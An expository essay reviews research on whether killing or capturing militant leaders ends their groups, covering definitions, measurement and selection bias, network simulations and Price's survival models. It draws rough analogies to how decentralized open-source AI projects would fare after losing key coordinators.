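# Removing leaders: evidence from militant groups and what it implies for decentralized AI projects

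## What leadership decapitation means and why its effect is hard to measure

Leadership decapitation is the killing or capture of a group's leaders to weaken or end the group. Governments use it mainly against terrorist and insurgent groups. It is prominent in Israeli and American counterterrorism, and the best-known case is the May 2011 raid in Pakistan in which American forces killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. Political scientists disagree about whether it works. Jordan (2019), in *Leadership Decapitation*, concludes that overall it does not, while Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, and Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, conclude that it helps governments. Whether such killings are lawful or right is a separate dispute.

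Civilian organizations lose leaders too. A loosely organized project to build artificial intelligence (AI) models depends on particular people, and those people resign, fall ill, quarrel, die or take jobs elsewhere. Research on militant groups offers a large body of evidence on how organizations hold together after sudden losses, which is relevant to whether such a project would stop without them. The comparison is rough, because AI developers are civilians and a colleague's move to another employer is very different from a commander's death in a missile strike.

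### What counts as decapitation

Jordan and Price both count arrests as well as killings, but they define leaders differently. Price counts only a group's primary leader or co-leaders, which gives him 204 killings and captures in a dataset of 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. Jordan's dataset has 1,276 instances from 1970 to 2016. Like Price, Johnston counts only the most powerful figure or figures in an insurgent organization, because he thinks it is too difficult to tell the upper, middle and lower ranks of a clandestine group apart. Tankel, in *No Silver Bullets*, his introduction to a roundtable on Jordan's book, defines decapitation more broadly, as the removal by death or arrest of the leader "or high-ranking leadership".

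The measured effect of decapitation depends partly on who counts as a leader. In *Article Review 15*, which reviews Price and Johnston together, Jordan (2012) argued that counting only top leaders may bias the results toward success and leaves unclear how many senior people a group had already lost before its leader was removed. She also mentions Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas. After his assassination, Hamas carried out four bus bombings in revenge, killing more than fifty people. A dataset limited to top leaders would probably omit him.

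Arresting ordinary members reduces a group's numbers, whereas decapitation rests on the idea that one person's absence will impair everyone else's work. Governments mix the two tactics. Most American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, as Jordan notes, so counting strikes does not measure the effect of decapitation.

Overthrowing a state's ruler is different again, and Jordan lists regime change separately from leadership targeting among the tactics open to governments. Airpower theorists use the term "regime decapitation", but a state has ministries, a treasury and usually a legal line of succession, and the attacker typically wants to change the state's conduct or install another government. Johnston quotes the political scientist Robert Pape's verdict that targeting enemy leaders "has never been effective", but Pape was writing about coercion in wars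 between states, so applying his verdict to militant groups takes further argument.

Militant groups also lose leaders who are not captured or killed. Price separately recorded 95 such changes, in which leaders were expelled, resigned, died naturally or by accident, or accepted a cease-fire and entered politics. These kinds of loss are more familiar in software projects.

### What counts as success

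Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, divides the debate into "optimists" and "pessimists". He writes that the optimists point to cases where the loss of a leader brought the demise of the group "or at least some reduction in levels of violence". These are very different results. A group may end, attack less often, kill fewer people, split into rivals, or lose the war to the government, and one of these can happen without the others.

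Price studies group mortality, the rate at which groups stop existing. He dates a group's start to its first attack. If a group goes two years without a violent attack, he treats it as inactive and dates its end to its last attack. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but he acknowledges that groups also go quiet to plan, regroup or wait for a better moment. A group that spent three years rebuilding without an attack would appear defunct during that time.

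He chose mortality partly because attack counts are so unreliable. In the Global Terrorism Database, one of the most widely used sources, 36 percent of attacks have no known perpetrator. These gaps can distort the apparent effect of killing a leader, as in the case of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, whom an American air strike killed in June 2006. Jordan, relying on that database, credits his group with 68 attacks in 2005 and five in 2006, which would suggest that the strike was very effective. Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State movement that grew out of the group, disputes these numbers in Tankel's roundtable. His collection includes 1,104 media statements that the movement issued in 2006, over 90 percent of which claim one or more specific attacks. Groups may exaggerate their attacks, but no plausible amount of exaggeration would explain the gap between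 these claims and a count of five.

Johnston's death count includes civilians, soldiers and insurgents, so he says it is not a direct measure of insurgent violence. A government offensive that killed many insurgents would raise the count.

When a group splits in two and both halves keep fighting under new names, a researcher has to decide whether the original group ended. Coding it as ended could record the group's end while violence is rising. Mergers require a similar decision. When one Salvadoran group joined the umbrella organization FMLN in 1980, Price counted it as active until the FMLN signed a peace agreement in 1991.

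Johnston counts a campaign as over when violence drops below a minimal threshold, and as a government victory only if it ends on terms favorable to the government. In his sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, a campaign had roughly a 9 percent chance of ending in any given year and the government had roughly a 5 percent chance of winning, so many campaigns ended without a government victory.

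With so many ways to measure success, the results are often mixed. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group, lost more than 90 percent of its members during the 1990s after Japanese police arrested its leader, yet it survived under the name Aleph. Al-Qaeda declined at times after bin Laden's death, but it had a new leader by June 2011 and kept adding affiliates. After a strike killed Zarqawi, his group replaced him with a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat, standardized its rules of succession and began to build the more structured Islamic State of Iraq. Whiteside considers this the clearest example he knows of a strike that backfired.

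The measured effect of removing a leader also depends on whether one looks at the leader's organization or the wider activity it is part of. Price observes that the cocaine industry did not suffer a catastrophic blow when a joint American and Colombian operation killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín drug cartel, in 1993. Whether killing him worked may therefore have opposite answers for his cartel and for the cocaine trade. The same distinction applies to AI, where stopping a project does not necessarily stop the work it was doing.

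Researchers also disagree about how long to wait before judging the effect. In an earlier study, Jordan asked whether a group survived for two years after losing its leader. Price objects that this test is too demanding and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term side effects. Jordan replies that when a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused the collapse. Both points seem right, so any fixed deadline is unsatisfactory. A longer wait makes the result depend more on what would have happened if the leader had not been removed.

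### The counterfactual problem

Measuring the effect of removing a leader requires knowing what would have happened if the leader had stayed, and nobody can observe this counterfactual. Researchers therefore compare groups that lost leaders with groups that didn't, but the comparison is misleading if the groups already differed in other ways. According to Johnston, the main reason to expect a difference is that leaders tend to be removed at key junctures, when a government may already be more likely to win or to lose.

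An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 weak groups, 60 of which will end within some period whatever the government does, and 100 strong groups, 10 of which will. Weak groups hide their leaders badly, so the police catch leaders in 80 of the weak groups and only 20 of the strong ones. Suppose also that capture has no effect.

| | Weak groups that end | Strong groups that end | All groups that end |
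|---|---|---|---|
| Leader captured | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Leader not captured | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

Weak groups end at a rate of 60 percent and strong groups at 10 percent, whether or not their leaders are captured. But the police reached weak groups more often, so half of the groups that lost leaders end, compared with a fifth of the others. An analyst who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that capture makes a group two and a half times as likely to end.

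The error can run the other way. Suppose the government focuses on the most dangerous groups and catches leaders in 20 weak groups and 80 strong ones. Then 20 percent of the groups that lost leaders end, compared with 50 percent of the rest, and a tactic that has no effect appears to help groups survive. Differences in how long groups last bias the comparison in the same direction, because a group that lasts thirty years has far more chances to lose a leader than one that lasts two.

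Real figures can be misread in the same way. In Price's data, 70 percent of the groups that lost a leader had ceased to exist by the end of his study. In Jordan's earlier data, as The Wilson Quarterly (2010) summarized them, 70 percent of the groups that had *not* lost a leader collapsed. Neither figure can show what decapitation does without a fair comparison.

A group's strength is hard to see from outside, so researchers cannot easily sort groups by strength before comparing them. Price adjusts for several traits, including a group's size, ideology and allies. He uses national income per person as a proxy for a government's ability to fight terrorism, and he calls this an imperfect measure. He could record only one aspect of a group's internal structure, whether it had one leader or several, and he describes this attempt as weak. Johnston instead compares successful attempts to remove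 leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which succeed.

### Decentralized AI projects

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on under a public license. A contributor who wants to improve it edits a copy and submits the change. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and publish releases, then approves the change, rejects it or asks for corrections. People who dislike the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and continue independently with their own version, called a fork. A fork has the original code but does not automatically get the project's name, passwords, money or contributors.

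An AI model's weights can also be copied. These are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and a computer needs them to run the model. When developers publish them, the model is said to have open weights. Anyone with a copy can then run or modify the model without asking, and the developers cannot recall copies already made. Open weights alone do not let a team repeat the training, which also requires the data, the training code and enough computing power. For a large model, that means many specialized processors, which someone has to pay for.

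A decentralized AI project is an effort to build or improve AI models by people spread over many places or employers, with no single owner who can command them all. Volunteers might write the code while a university group prepares data and a company lends processors. Someone still has to combine these contributions. A coordinator is a person who assigns work, holds access or money, or settles disputes. For example, a coordinator might decide which of two training runs gets the processors this month, hold the computing account in their own name, or be trusted by both sides in a dispute over incompatible designs. Some coordinators are also maintainers. Coordinators' authority rests mostly on consent, since a volunteer who disagrees can leave.

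The outcome measures for militant groups have rough counterparts for decentralized AI projects. A project may publish nothing for a long time, release less often, produce weaker models or break into competing forks. But when a project dissolves, other people still have its published code and weights, and a militant group leaves nothing quite like that behind.

### Price's two conditions

Price argues that decapitation can work only if the leader is important to the organization's success and difficult to replace. There is no reason to expect a group to do worse without an unimportant leader, and a leader it can easily replace may not be worth removing.

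The Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement that rose against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and 1987, seems to have met both conditions. It relied on the charisma and operational skill of its leader, Rohana Wijeweera. According to Johnston, once the authorities captured Wijeweera, his subordinates failed to carry out the operations he had planned, and the government quickly defeated the movement in each uprising. Drug cartels meet only the condition about importance. Price grants that their leaders matter, but the profits attract a steady supply of successors.

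Price believes that terrorist groups generally meet both conditions, partly because secrecy discourages them from writing down how they operate or training replacements. Jordan objects that many groups, including al-Qaeda in Iraq, keep records and build routines despite the risk, and that a theory that treats all terrorist groups as fragile will predict successful decapitation too often. Jordan's objection is strong, but it doesn't refute the conditions themselves. It is more useful to check whether each organization meets them than to assume that all terrorist groups do.

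The questions of whether a leader matters and whether succession is difficult also apply to decentralized AI projects, where they are fairly concrete. A coordinator matters if the others cannot get the computing account, the money or the agreement they need without that person. Succession is difficult if only one person knows how to run the training, or if the contributors trust one person and nobody else. Public code and open records should make replacement easier than it is in a group that hides from the police. Price cites a warning from the organizational theorist Glenn Carroll against treating all kinds of succession as if they were the same. By the same reasoning, a rate of collapse estimated from terrorist groups cannot simply be applied to software developers.

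## Theories and network models of losing a leader

How hard a leader is to replace depends partly on why people obey. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three kinds of authority. Legal authority comes from formal rules, traditional authority from custom, and charismatic authority from followers' belief that a particular person has exceptional gifts. A new manager inherits the old manager's legal authority along with the job. But people who obeyed a prophet because of his gifts don't have that reason to obey his deputy, so the prophet's death may leave nobody who can command them.

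A leader's personal authority can also pass gradually into offices, rules and a settled doctrine that other people can teach, a process Weber called the "routinization of charisma". A movement might therefore collapse if it lost its founder in its second year, when only he could explain what it stood for, but survive the same loss twenty years later. Much of the disagreement between Price and Jordan is about how often militant groups make this transition.

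### Violence, secrecy and values

Price thinks terrorist groups meet his two conditions because they are violent, clandestine and built around values instead of profit. Shared danger makes members of a violent group cohesive, and he cites research suggesting that very cohesive organizations tend to become unstable when their leadership changes. The leader of an illegal group also has no legal authority and must rely more on charisma to persuade people to risk their lives.

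Written procedures that would help a successor would also help the police, as Price illustrates with al-Qaeda records found at Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007. Leaders may also be too suspicious of their own followers to train a deputy. Abu Nidal, who headed a Palestinian militant organization, suspected a plot and had 170 followers murdered in a single night.

On values, Price borrows a distinction from the leadership scholar James MacGregor Burns. Transactional leaders give people rewards, such as a salary, in exchange for their work. Transformational leaders change what people believe and persuade them to make sacrifices. A drug cartel can run on transactions, and a new leader can keep paying its members. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing West German group, could not replace its leader Andreas Baader so easily after his arrest. The next generation may have been better organizers, but they lacked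 his ideological standing, and rivalries between managers and ideologues divided the group.

Price thinks the three traits matter most in combination. Cartels have only the first two, and he cites a leaked 2010 report in which US Customs and Border Protection concluded that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. As in the Escobar case, that finding is about the trade, not any one cartel.

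An open-source AI project is neither violent nor clandestine, so its leader may matter less than a terrorist group's. Price notes that researchers have struggled to show that company leaders have much effect on performance, partly because boards, regulators and markets limit what a leader can do. But volunteers who joined a project for its ideals might reject a competent replacement who doesn't share them.

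### Bureaucracy and communal support

Jordan expects a group to withstand the loss of its leader if it has a bureaucracy or strong support from the people around it. She explained why in *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, which she wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center soon after the bin Laden raid. A bureaucratic group has administrative staff, a hierarchy and a system of rules, and groups tend to acquire these as they age and grow. In The Cipher Brief she adds that such groups have clear ways to choose a successor and standard procedures to follow in the meantime. If the leader dies, the treasurer can still pay people and the deputies know who is in charge.

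Communal support comes from sympathizers outside the group, who provide money, recruits and concealment and can continue to do so after a leader's death. They may also preserve the group's ideas. Religious and separatist doctrines are usually rooted in a community that predates the group, whereas a small Marxist faction may rely on ideas its leader devised. Jordan's book treats ideology as a third variable for this reason.

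Hamas has all of these advantages in her account. It combines a hierarchy at the top with fairly independent local networks, and it runs schools and social services. Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. The killings temporarily disrupted the organization, but they caused outrage that increased its support, and Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections in 2006. Many things affect an election result, so the victory is weak evidence about the killings. The mechanism still matters because an attack on a leader can increase the support that helps a group survive.

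The theory predicts that small, young and ideological groups will be fragile and that large, old, religious or separatist ones will be resilient. Jordan (2014) therefore judged in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that bin Laden's death was unlikely to cause a significant decline in al-Qaeda. The theory is hard to test, and her statistical work relies largely on age, size and type as substitutes for direct measures of bureaucracy and support. But an old group has already survived a good deal and may be robust for reasons unrelated to its bureaucracy.

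Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, illustrates the difficulty. Price says its leader, Abimael Guzmán, feared a coup so much that he prepared nobody to command in his absence. Jordan argues that by Guzmán's arrest in 1992, the group was so institutionalized that his version of Marxism no longer depended on him. Both could be right, since members can know a doctrine thoroughly without having anyone ready to lead them. But if researchers decide how institutionalized a group was only after learning whether it survived, they can make either theory fit.

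Researchers also disagree about where bureaucracy comes from. *Organizational context matters* (2019) traces it to a group's founding conditions and argues that groups formed around a shared identity are less likely to build institutions and more likely to depend on charismatic leaders. Jordan, however, expects a shared religious or national identity to help a group survive. Predicting what will happen to a group therefore requires knowing both whether it has such an identity and whether it has built anything that works without the leader.

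### Followers whom the leader held back

A group that survives losing its leader may still behave differently. Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. The agent may have different aims, and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. This is a particular problem for militant leaders, because close supervision requires messages and records that the police might find. Price cites the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's argument that lower-level members are less committed to a group's objectives than its leaders are.

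Principal-agent theory predicts that a group could become both weaker and more indiscriminate after its leader dies, but only if the leader had restrained his followers. For example, a leader might forbid attacks on civilians because they would reduce public support for the group, while some local commanders want revenge or easier targets. If he dies, nobody may be able to punish those commanders for ignoring the rule. If he had instead been pushing reluctant followers toward violence, his death should reduce it. Less committed followers might also steal money or go home. In an AI project, the equivalent of losing a restraining leader would be contributors releasing a model that a departed coordinator had wanted to test further.

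### Stars, rings and hubs

Network models show who is in contact with whom, but not why people obey. Each person is a node and each relationship is a link. In a star of ten people, one person, the hub, has a link to each of the other nine, who have no links to one another. Removing the hub leaves nine isolated people. In a ring of ten, each person has a link to two neighbors, and removing any one person leaves the other nine connected in a chain.

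If a randomly chosen person leaves the star, there is a 90 percent chance that it is not the hub, in which case everyone else stays connected. The ring stays connected after any single loss, but it becomes a chain of nine people and is more vulnerable to a second loss, because removing any of the seven people in the chain's interior breaks it in two. The ring is also slower. A message between two outer members of the star takes two steps, while a message can take up to five in the ring and up to eight in the chain.

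Large networks behave similarly. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, nearly every node had about four links, while in the other, most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random from the network with hubs did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the network without hubs, it made little difference which nodes they removed.

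They also found that the network with hubs broke into small fragments after losing about 18 percent of its nodes when they removed the best-connected nodes first. The even network broke up after losing about 28 percent, whichever way they chose the nodes. When they removed nodes at random, the network with hubs shrank slowly and had no such breaking point.

Losing one hub may do little to a large network with many hubs, although these results are sometimes taken to mean that any network with hubs will collapse without its leader. In a network of 10,000 nodes, 5 percent is 500 nodes and 18 percent is 1,800, far more than a single leader. The star is an extreme case because one person provides every connection.

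### Simulations on criminal networks

Some real groups do look fragile in simulations. Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks Through Data Analysis*, used court documents on two Sicilian Mafia clans to build one network of 101 people linked by meetings and another of 100 linked by phone calls. Removing fewer than 5 percent of the people, about five, shrank the largest connected part of the network by 70 percent.

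In *Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates* (2015), Agreste, Catanese and colleagues obtained opposite results from two sets of Mafia data. A phone network of 1,716 people broke up quickly when the researchers removed its best-connected members. A second network of 104 people, in which two people were linked if they had taken part in the same crime or police had seen them together, was extremely robust. Its members had about 50 links each on average, compared with about 10 in the phone network. Some of this difference must come from the definition of a link, since ten people who take part in one crime have 45 links between them, even if some of them barely know each other.

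In both studies, the remaining members do nothing about their losses, but Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated a network that replaces lost members. According to the summary in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they reconstructed a cannabis-growing network from arrest records and Dutch police intelligence from 2008 to 2012. They tested five ways of removing people, including removal at random, and three ways the network might recover. None of the removals was effective, and some made the network more efficient, probably because it had been working inefficiently and the losses forced its members to reorganize. Recently established networks were easier to disrupt, which fits Jordan's expectation about young groups. However, a more efficient network is also more visible, so sustained police work may succeed where a single operation fails.

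van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, let the simulated people make choices. Each of them weighs the benefits of crime against the risks, decides whether to take part, and forms or drops ties with people in other roles. The researchers fitted this model to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. After simulated arrests, many networks returned to their earlier level of activity. Arresting people in central positions reduced crime at first, but the effect was temporary. In some simulations crime increased while the number of ties fell, which would make the network harder for police to see.

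The scale of removal also matters. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated an online drug market using data on 7,295 users and found that removing central members on a large scale was effective. Real police operations may fall far short of the simulated ones. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) studied a Brazilian operation against a ring that shared child sexual abuse material and found that the arrests affected the network about as much as random removals would have.

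### What the models leave out

Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable. The gaps are especially serious for leaders, who have the most reason to hide. Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, used the same two Mafia networks as Cavallaro and colleagues and identified four bosses in the meetings data but none in the phone data. Agreste and colleagues found that leaders had the fewest links in a network based on shared crimes, and note that Mafia bosses often send orders in handwritten notes. A boss who speaks only to one trusted messenger has only one link, so removing him from a model would have little effect. Missing links can also make a group look too fragile. If the nine outer members of a star network meet every week without their phones, phone records will show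 nine isolated people after the hub's arrest, even though all nine are still in contact.

A model with a fixed network cannot show how a group recovers. The nine could choose a new hub, who would need only eight new links to rebuild the star, and in a bureaucratic group everyone would already know whom to call. Cavallaro and colleagues acknowledge having no data on how the clans restored communication after arrests. In their simulations it made almost no difference whether police arrested people one or five at a time, which they attribute to the missing data. A fixed list of people also leaves out recruitment. If a leader's death angers the community and twenty people join, the model counts only the loss of the leader.

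Models that allow adaptation have a different weakness. Van Elteren and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats ties between roles as equal in both directions, although real leaders usually direct subordinates. It therefore cannot test what happens when people lose someone whose orders they obey, which is the loss Weber's theory is about. A group can also stay connected but lose the knowledge it needs. The chain of nine can still exchange messages, but these won't help much if the missing person was the only one who knew how to do the work.

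The evidence that networks recover comes mostly from the profit-driven drug trade, where Price would expect them to recover. Contributors to an open-source AI project may take part for reasons other than profit, and the project may have no reward to offer a successor for the extra work.

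## Comparing groups that lost leaders with groups that did not

Researchers have tested these theories by studying what happened to many groups after they lost their leaders. The datasets have grown from 19 movements in 2004 to 1,276 removals in Jordan's 2019 book, but researchers still disagree, largely because they define success and handle time differently.

### The early studies

Langdon, Sarapu and Wells (2004), in *Targeting the Leadership of Terrorist and Insurgent Movements*, studied 19 movements, each with more than about a hundred followers, that had gone through 35 leadership crises since 1750. They sorted 31 of the crises by outcome. The movement disbanded after eight, became less radical after six, became more radical after one and continued much as before after sixteen. They concluded that a movement can generally survive the loss of its leader.

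The rate of eight in 31 could be high or low, because Langdon and colleagues did not collect a comparison set of movements that had not lost leaders. Their sample is also very mixed, and Price points out that it includes both Shining Path and the Mormon Church. Some of the coding is doubtful, since the second crisis of a Cameroonian independence movement is listed both among the movements that disbanded and among those that became less radical.

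With so few cases, excluding one can change a finding. Langdon and colleagues report that all seven movements whose followers credited the leader with divine or supernatural powers survived a crisis. But they left out Shining Path's collapse after its leader's arrest because they considered the circumstances unusual. Including it would make the result one failure in eight crises.

In *Testing the Snake Head Strategy*, Aaron Mannes (2008) used data on 71 terrorist groups and 60 leader removals to test whether groups attacked less often after losing a leader. According to Price, his results were mixed and mostly not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. Johnston quotes Mannes as finding only "some indication" that removals reduce attacks. Comparing a group's attacks before and after a removal can also overstate the removal's effect. If governments tend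 to strike when a group is unusually active, its attacks will probably fall from that peak even if the strike misses.

### Jordan's two-year test

Jordan's 2009 article, *When Heads Roll*, covers 298 removals between 1945 and 2004. She counted a removal as a success if the group collapsed within two years, and compared the collapse rate with that of groups that had kept their leaders. She concluded that decapitation is ineffective and may be counterproductive. Price summarizes her as finding that decapitation often prolonged the lives of groups that would otherwise have dissolved.

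In her 2014 article and 2019 book, Jordan mainly asks why some groups survive. The book covers more than four times as many removals as the 2009 article but reaches a similar overall conclusion.

The success rate depends on whether one counts removals or groups. If a sample contains only one group, which loses five leaders and collapses after the fifth, the success rate is one in five by removal but 100 percent by group. Price's data cover 204 killings and captures of leaders in 131 groups, 40 of which ended within two years of losing a leader. The success rate is therefore 31 percent by group but 20 percent by removal. Datasets that include lower-ranking leaders usually have more removals per group, so their success rates per removal tend to be lower.

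A fair baseline for a two-year test is also hard to find. The two years start when a group loses its leader, but a group that never loses one has no equivalent start date. If a researcher instead checks whether that group ever collapsed, it may have had twenty years to do so.

### Why long-lived groups distort the comparison

A group that lasts longer has more time in which to lose a leader, and this alone can make losing a leader look beneficial. Suppose every group has a 10 percent chance of ending each year and a 5 percent chance of losing its leader, and that the loss has no effect. On average, about seven years pass before either happens. Groups that end before losing a leader therefore last about seven years. Groups that lose a leader first have already lasted about seven years and can expect another ten, so they last about 17 years on average. An analyst who compared the two averages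 would conclude that losing a leader more than doubles a group's life.

A survival model avoids this mistake by comparing groups of the same age. Medical researchers use such models to compare treatments, and Price used a common type, the Cox model. It estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a group will end at a given age if it has lasted that long:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β′x)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, x represents the group's traits and circumstances, including whether it has lost a leader, and β represents the weight the model gives to each. The exponential of the weight on losing a leader is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that a group that has lost its leader is twice as likely to end in a given period as a similar group of the same age that has not. A ratio of 1 means the loss makes no difference.

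Each time a group ends, a survival model compares it with the groups that were still active at the same age. A group that loses its leader in its twenty-fifth year counts as having a leader until then. In the invented example, groups end at a rate of 10 percent a year both before and after losing a leader, so the model would correctly give a ratio of 1.

Groups still active when the study ended in 2008 also provide information. A group that began attacking in 1998 and was still doing so in 2008 lasted at least ten years, even though nobody knows when it will end. But comparing groups of the same age does not remove the bias that arises when police mostly catch the leaders of weak groups.

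### Price's estimates

Price's 207 groups came from 65 countries. He normally included a group only if it had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, but he also included groups on the terrorism lists of major powers. He estimated that the groups lasted 16.2 years on average, whereas the political scientist David Rapoport suggested, in an often-cited estimate, that perhaps 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year. Price's entry rule explains some of the difference, because it leaves out groups that attacked once or twice and vanished.

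The rule also makes his results less reliable for very young groups. If police arrest a leader after a group's second attack, the group will probably never enter the dataset if it collapses, but may if it recovers and attacks twice more.

Price did not know how long the effect of losing a leader lasts, so he assumed in turn that it lasts indefinitely, for two years, and only during the year of the loss. Depending on the assumption, groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that did not.

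These ratios seem to conflict with Jordan's conclusion partly because Jordan asks whether removing a leader can be relied on to end a group, while Price asks whether it makes the group's end more likely. In Price's data, only about 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, and Jordan emphasizes the other 70 percent. As a rough guide, a group with an average life of 16 years has about a 12 percent chance of ending in any two-year period. A rate of 30 percent would then be a considerable increase, though most groups would still survive.

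Price and Jordan disagree about whether losing a leader makes a group more likely to end at all. Price's method is better on this question because Jordan compares collapse rates without adjusting for how long groups last, although selection may still inflate Price's estimates.

### How quickly the effect fades

In another model, Price let the effect of losing a leader change over time and obtained this formula:

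hazard ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

Here t is a number of years. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for a group that otherwise had an illustrative 2 percent chance of ending in a given year.

| t | Calculation | Hazard ratio | Chance of ending that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e^2.17 | 8.8 | 16% |
| 10 | e^1.44 | 4.2 | 8% |
| 20 | e^0.71 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 30 | e^−0.02 | 1.0 | 2% |

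The ratio halves about every nine and a half years. Price writes that decapitation may have no effect after approximately twenty years, but by his formula a group that lost its leader would still be twice as likely to end at that point as one that did not, and the ratio would not reach 1 until almost thirty years. He bases the remark on a graph of the effect over time, and he probably means that by twenty years the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a ratio of 1, which is a weaker claim than saying the effect has disappeared.

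It is also unclear what t measures. In the main text, Price treats it as the group's age and advises governments to remove leaders early. In a footnote, he defines it as the number of years since the leader's removal. Losing its leader today would make a twenty-year-old group twice as likely to end if t is the group's age, but almost nine times as likely if t is the time since the loss. Price's advice to act early depends on t being the group's age, and so does his expectation that bin Laden's death would damage al-Qaeda less than it would have in the group's early years.

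### The raw counts

Price also published counts of the groups that ended and survived:

| | Ended after losing a leader | Ended without losing a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 members | 36 of 37 | 8 of 11 |
| 100–999 members | 39 of 63 | 13 of 24 |
| 1,000–10,000 members | 14 of 25 | 13 of 27 |
| More than 10,000 members | 4 of 6 | 10 of 14 |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 | 15 of 19 |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 | 23 of 38 |
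| Right-wing | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Religious | 17 of 36 | 4 of 17 |
| **All groups** | **93 of 131** | **44 of 76** |

These counts don't quite match his text. Price writes that 131 groups ended and 76 were still active, but the counts add up to 137 and 70. In the table, 131 and 76 are the numbers of groups that did and did not lose a leader, so he may have mixed up the two pairs of figures. He also writes that 19 religious groups ended, while the table has 21. These small discrepancies would not by themselves change his main result.

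The raw difference is modest. Of the groups that lost a leader, 71 percent ended, compared with 58 percent of the others. The hazard ratios are much larger, partly because the model accounts for the years that groups survived before losing a leader. Price's result therefore depends heavily on when groups lost their leaders and when they ended, which simple counts do not measure.

Timing can also mislead. Suppose police arrest a group's leader and most of its members in one raid and seize its weapons. If the group never attacks again, the model will link its end to the loss of the leader, although the other arrests may have mattered more.

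### Leaders who died naturally or left

Price knew that critics might attribute his result to weak groups and careless leaders rather than to the loss of leaders, so he examined leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since no government had chosen when they died. Groups that lost a leader in this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that did not. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if such deaths had no effect, which is above the 5 percent limit researchers usually use.

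He takes this as evidence against selection bias, and finds it impressive because several of the leaders had long illnesses that gave their groups time to prepare. The test supports the idea that leaders matter, but it does not show that his estimate for killings and captures is accurate, because police could still have caught leaders more often in groups that were already failing. The ratio for natural deaths is also lower than any of his main estimates for decapitation, as one would expect if those estimates were somewhat inflated.

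Only 16 groups had a leader die naturally, and none of them ended that year. This is surprising if losing a leader is very damaging in itself. Suppose each group had a 4 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year. If a natural death raised that risk about sevenfold, as Price estimates for killings and captures in the year they occur, about four of the 16 groups would be expected to end that year. Langdon and colleagues found only two movements whose leaders died naturally, and both continued with few changes. These groups may have survived because they had time to prepare for the death. If so, the suddenness of a loss matters as well as the leader's absence.

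Price also looked at leaders who resigned or whose groups forced them out. In the year of the change, a group was 4.7 times as likely to end after a resignation, 5.8 times after an ouster, and 7.2 times after a killing or capture. He found no statistically significant difference among these effects. He inferred that governments might hasten a group's end by exploiting its internal disputes.

But groups in trouble are more likely to quarrel, and their leaders are more likely to quit. A leader's decision to accept a cease-fire and enter politics may also itself end the group's violence. This makes it especially hard to separate the effect of a leader's resignation from the effect of whatever caused it.

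### Which groups survive

Jordan and Price agree more about age than about other factors. Jordan writes that both studies found removing leaders to be much less effective against groups more than twenty years old. Price's formula supports the general claim that it works less well against older groups better than it supports the twenty-year threshold. But Johnston found that removing leaders may have a larger effect in older insurgent campaigns, perhaps because it breaks morale after a long fight. Jordan objects that Johnston only divided campaigns at ten years, which puts eleven-year-old and forty-year-old campaigns together. The results need not conflict, since Johnston studied how wars end and the other two studied how long groups last.

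Jordan finds that larger groups are more resilient, while Price finds no significant effect of size in any of three models. His raw counts are closer to Jordan's result, though. Of the 48 groups with fewer than 100 members, 44 ended, compared with 93 of the 159 larger groups. Small groups may have ended more often for reasons other than size, perhaps because more of them operated in rich countries, where Price found that groups were more likely to end. He estimates that a roughly 2.7-fold increase in national income per person raised group mortality by about half.

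Price concludes that small groups are just as durable as large ones, but he only failed to find a significant difference, which doesn't show that there is none. Only 11 of the smallest groups never lost a leader, so we can't learn much from the data about whether losing one is especially dangerous for groups that size.

**Bureaucratization.** Price measured structure roughly, by whether a group had one leader or several, and found that it had no significant effect. If charisma gradually passes into offices and rules, as Weber thought, losing a founder should usually do more damage than losing a later leader. Price could not establish whether it does, but he found that groups still led by a founder were less likely to end than other groups.

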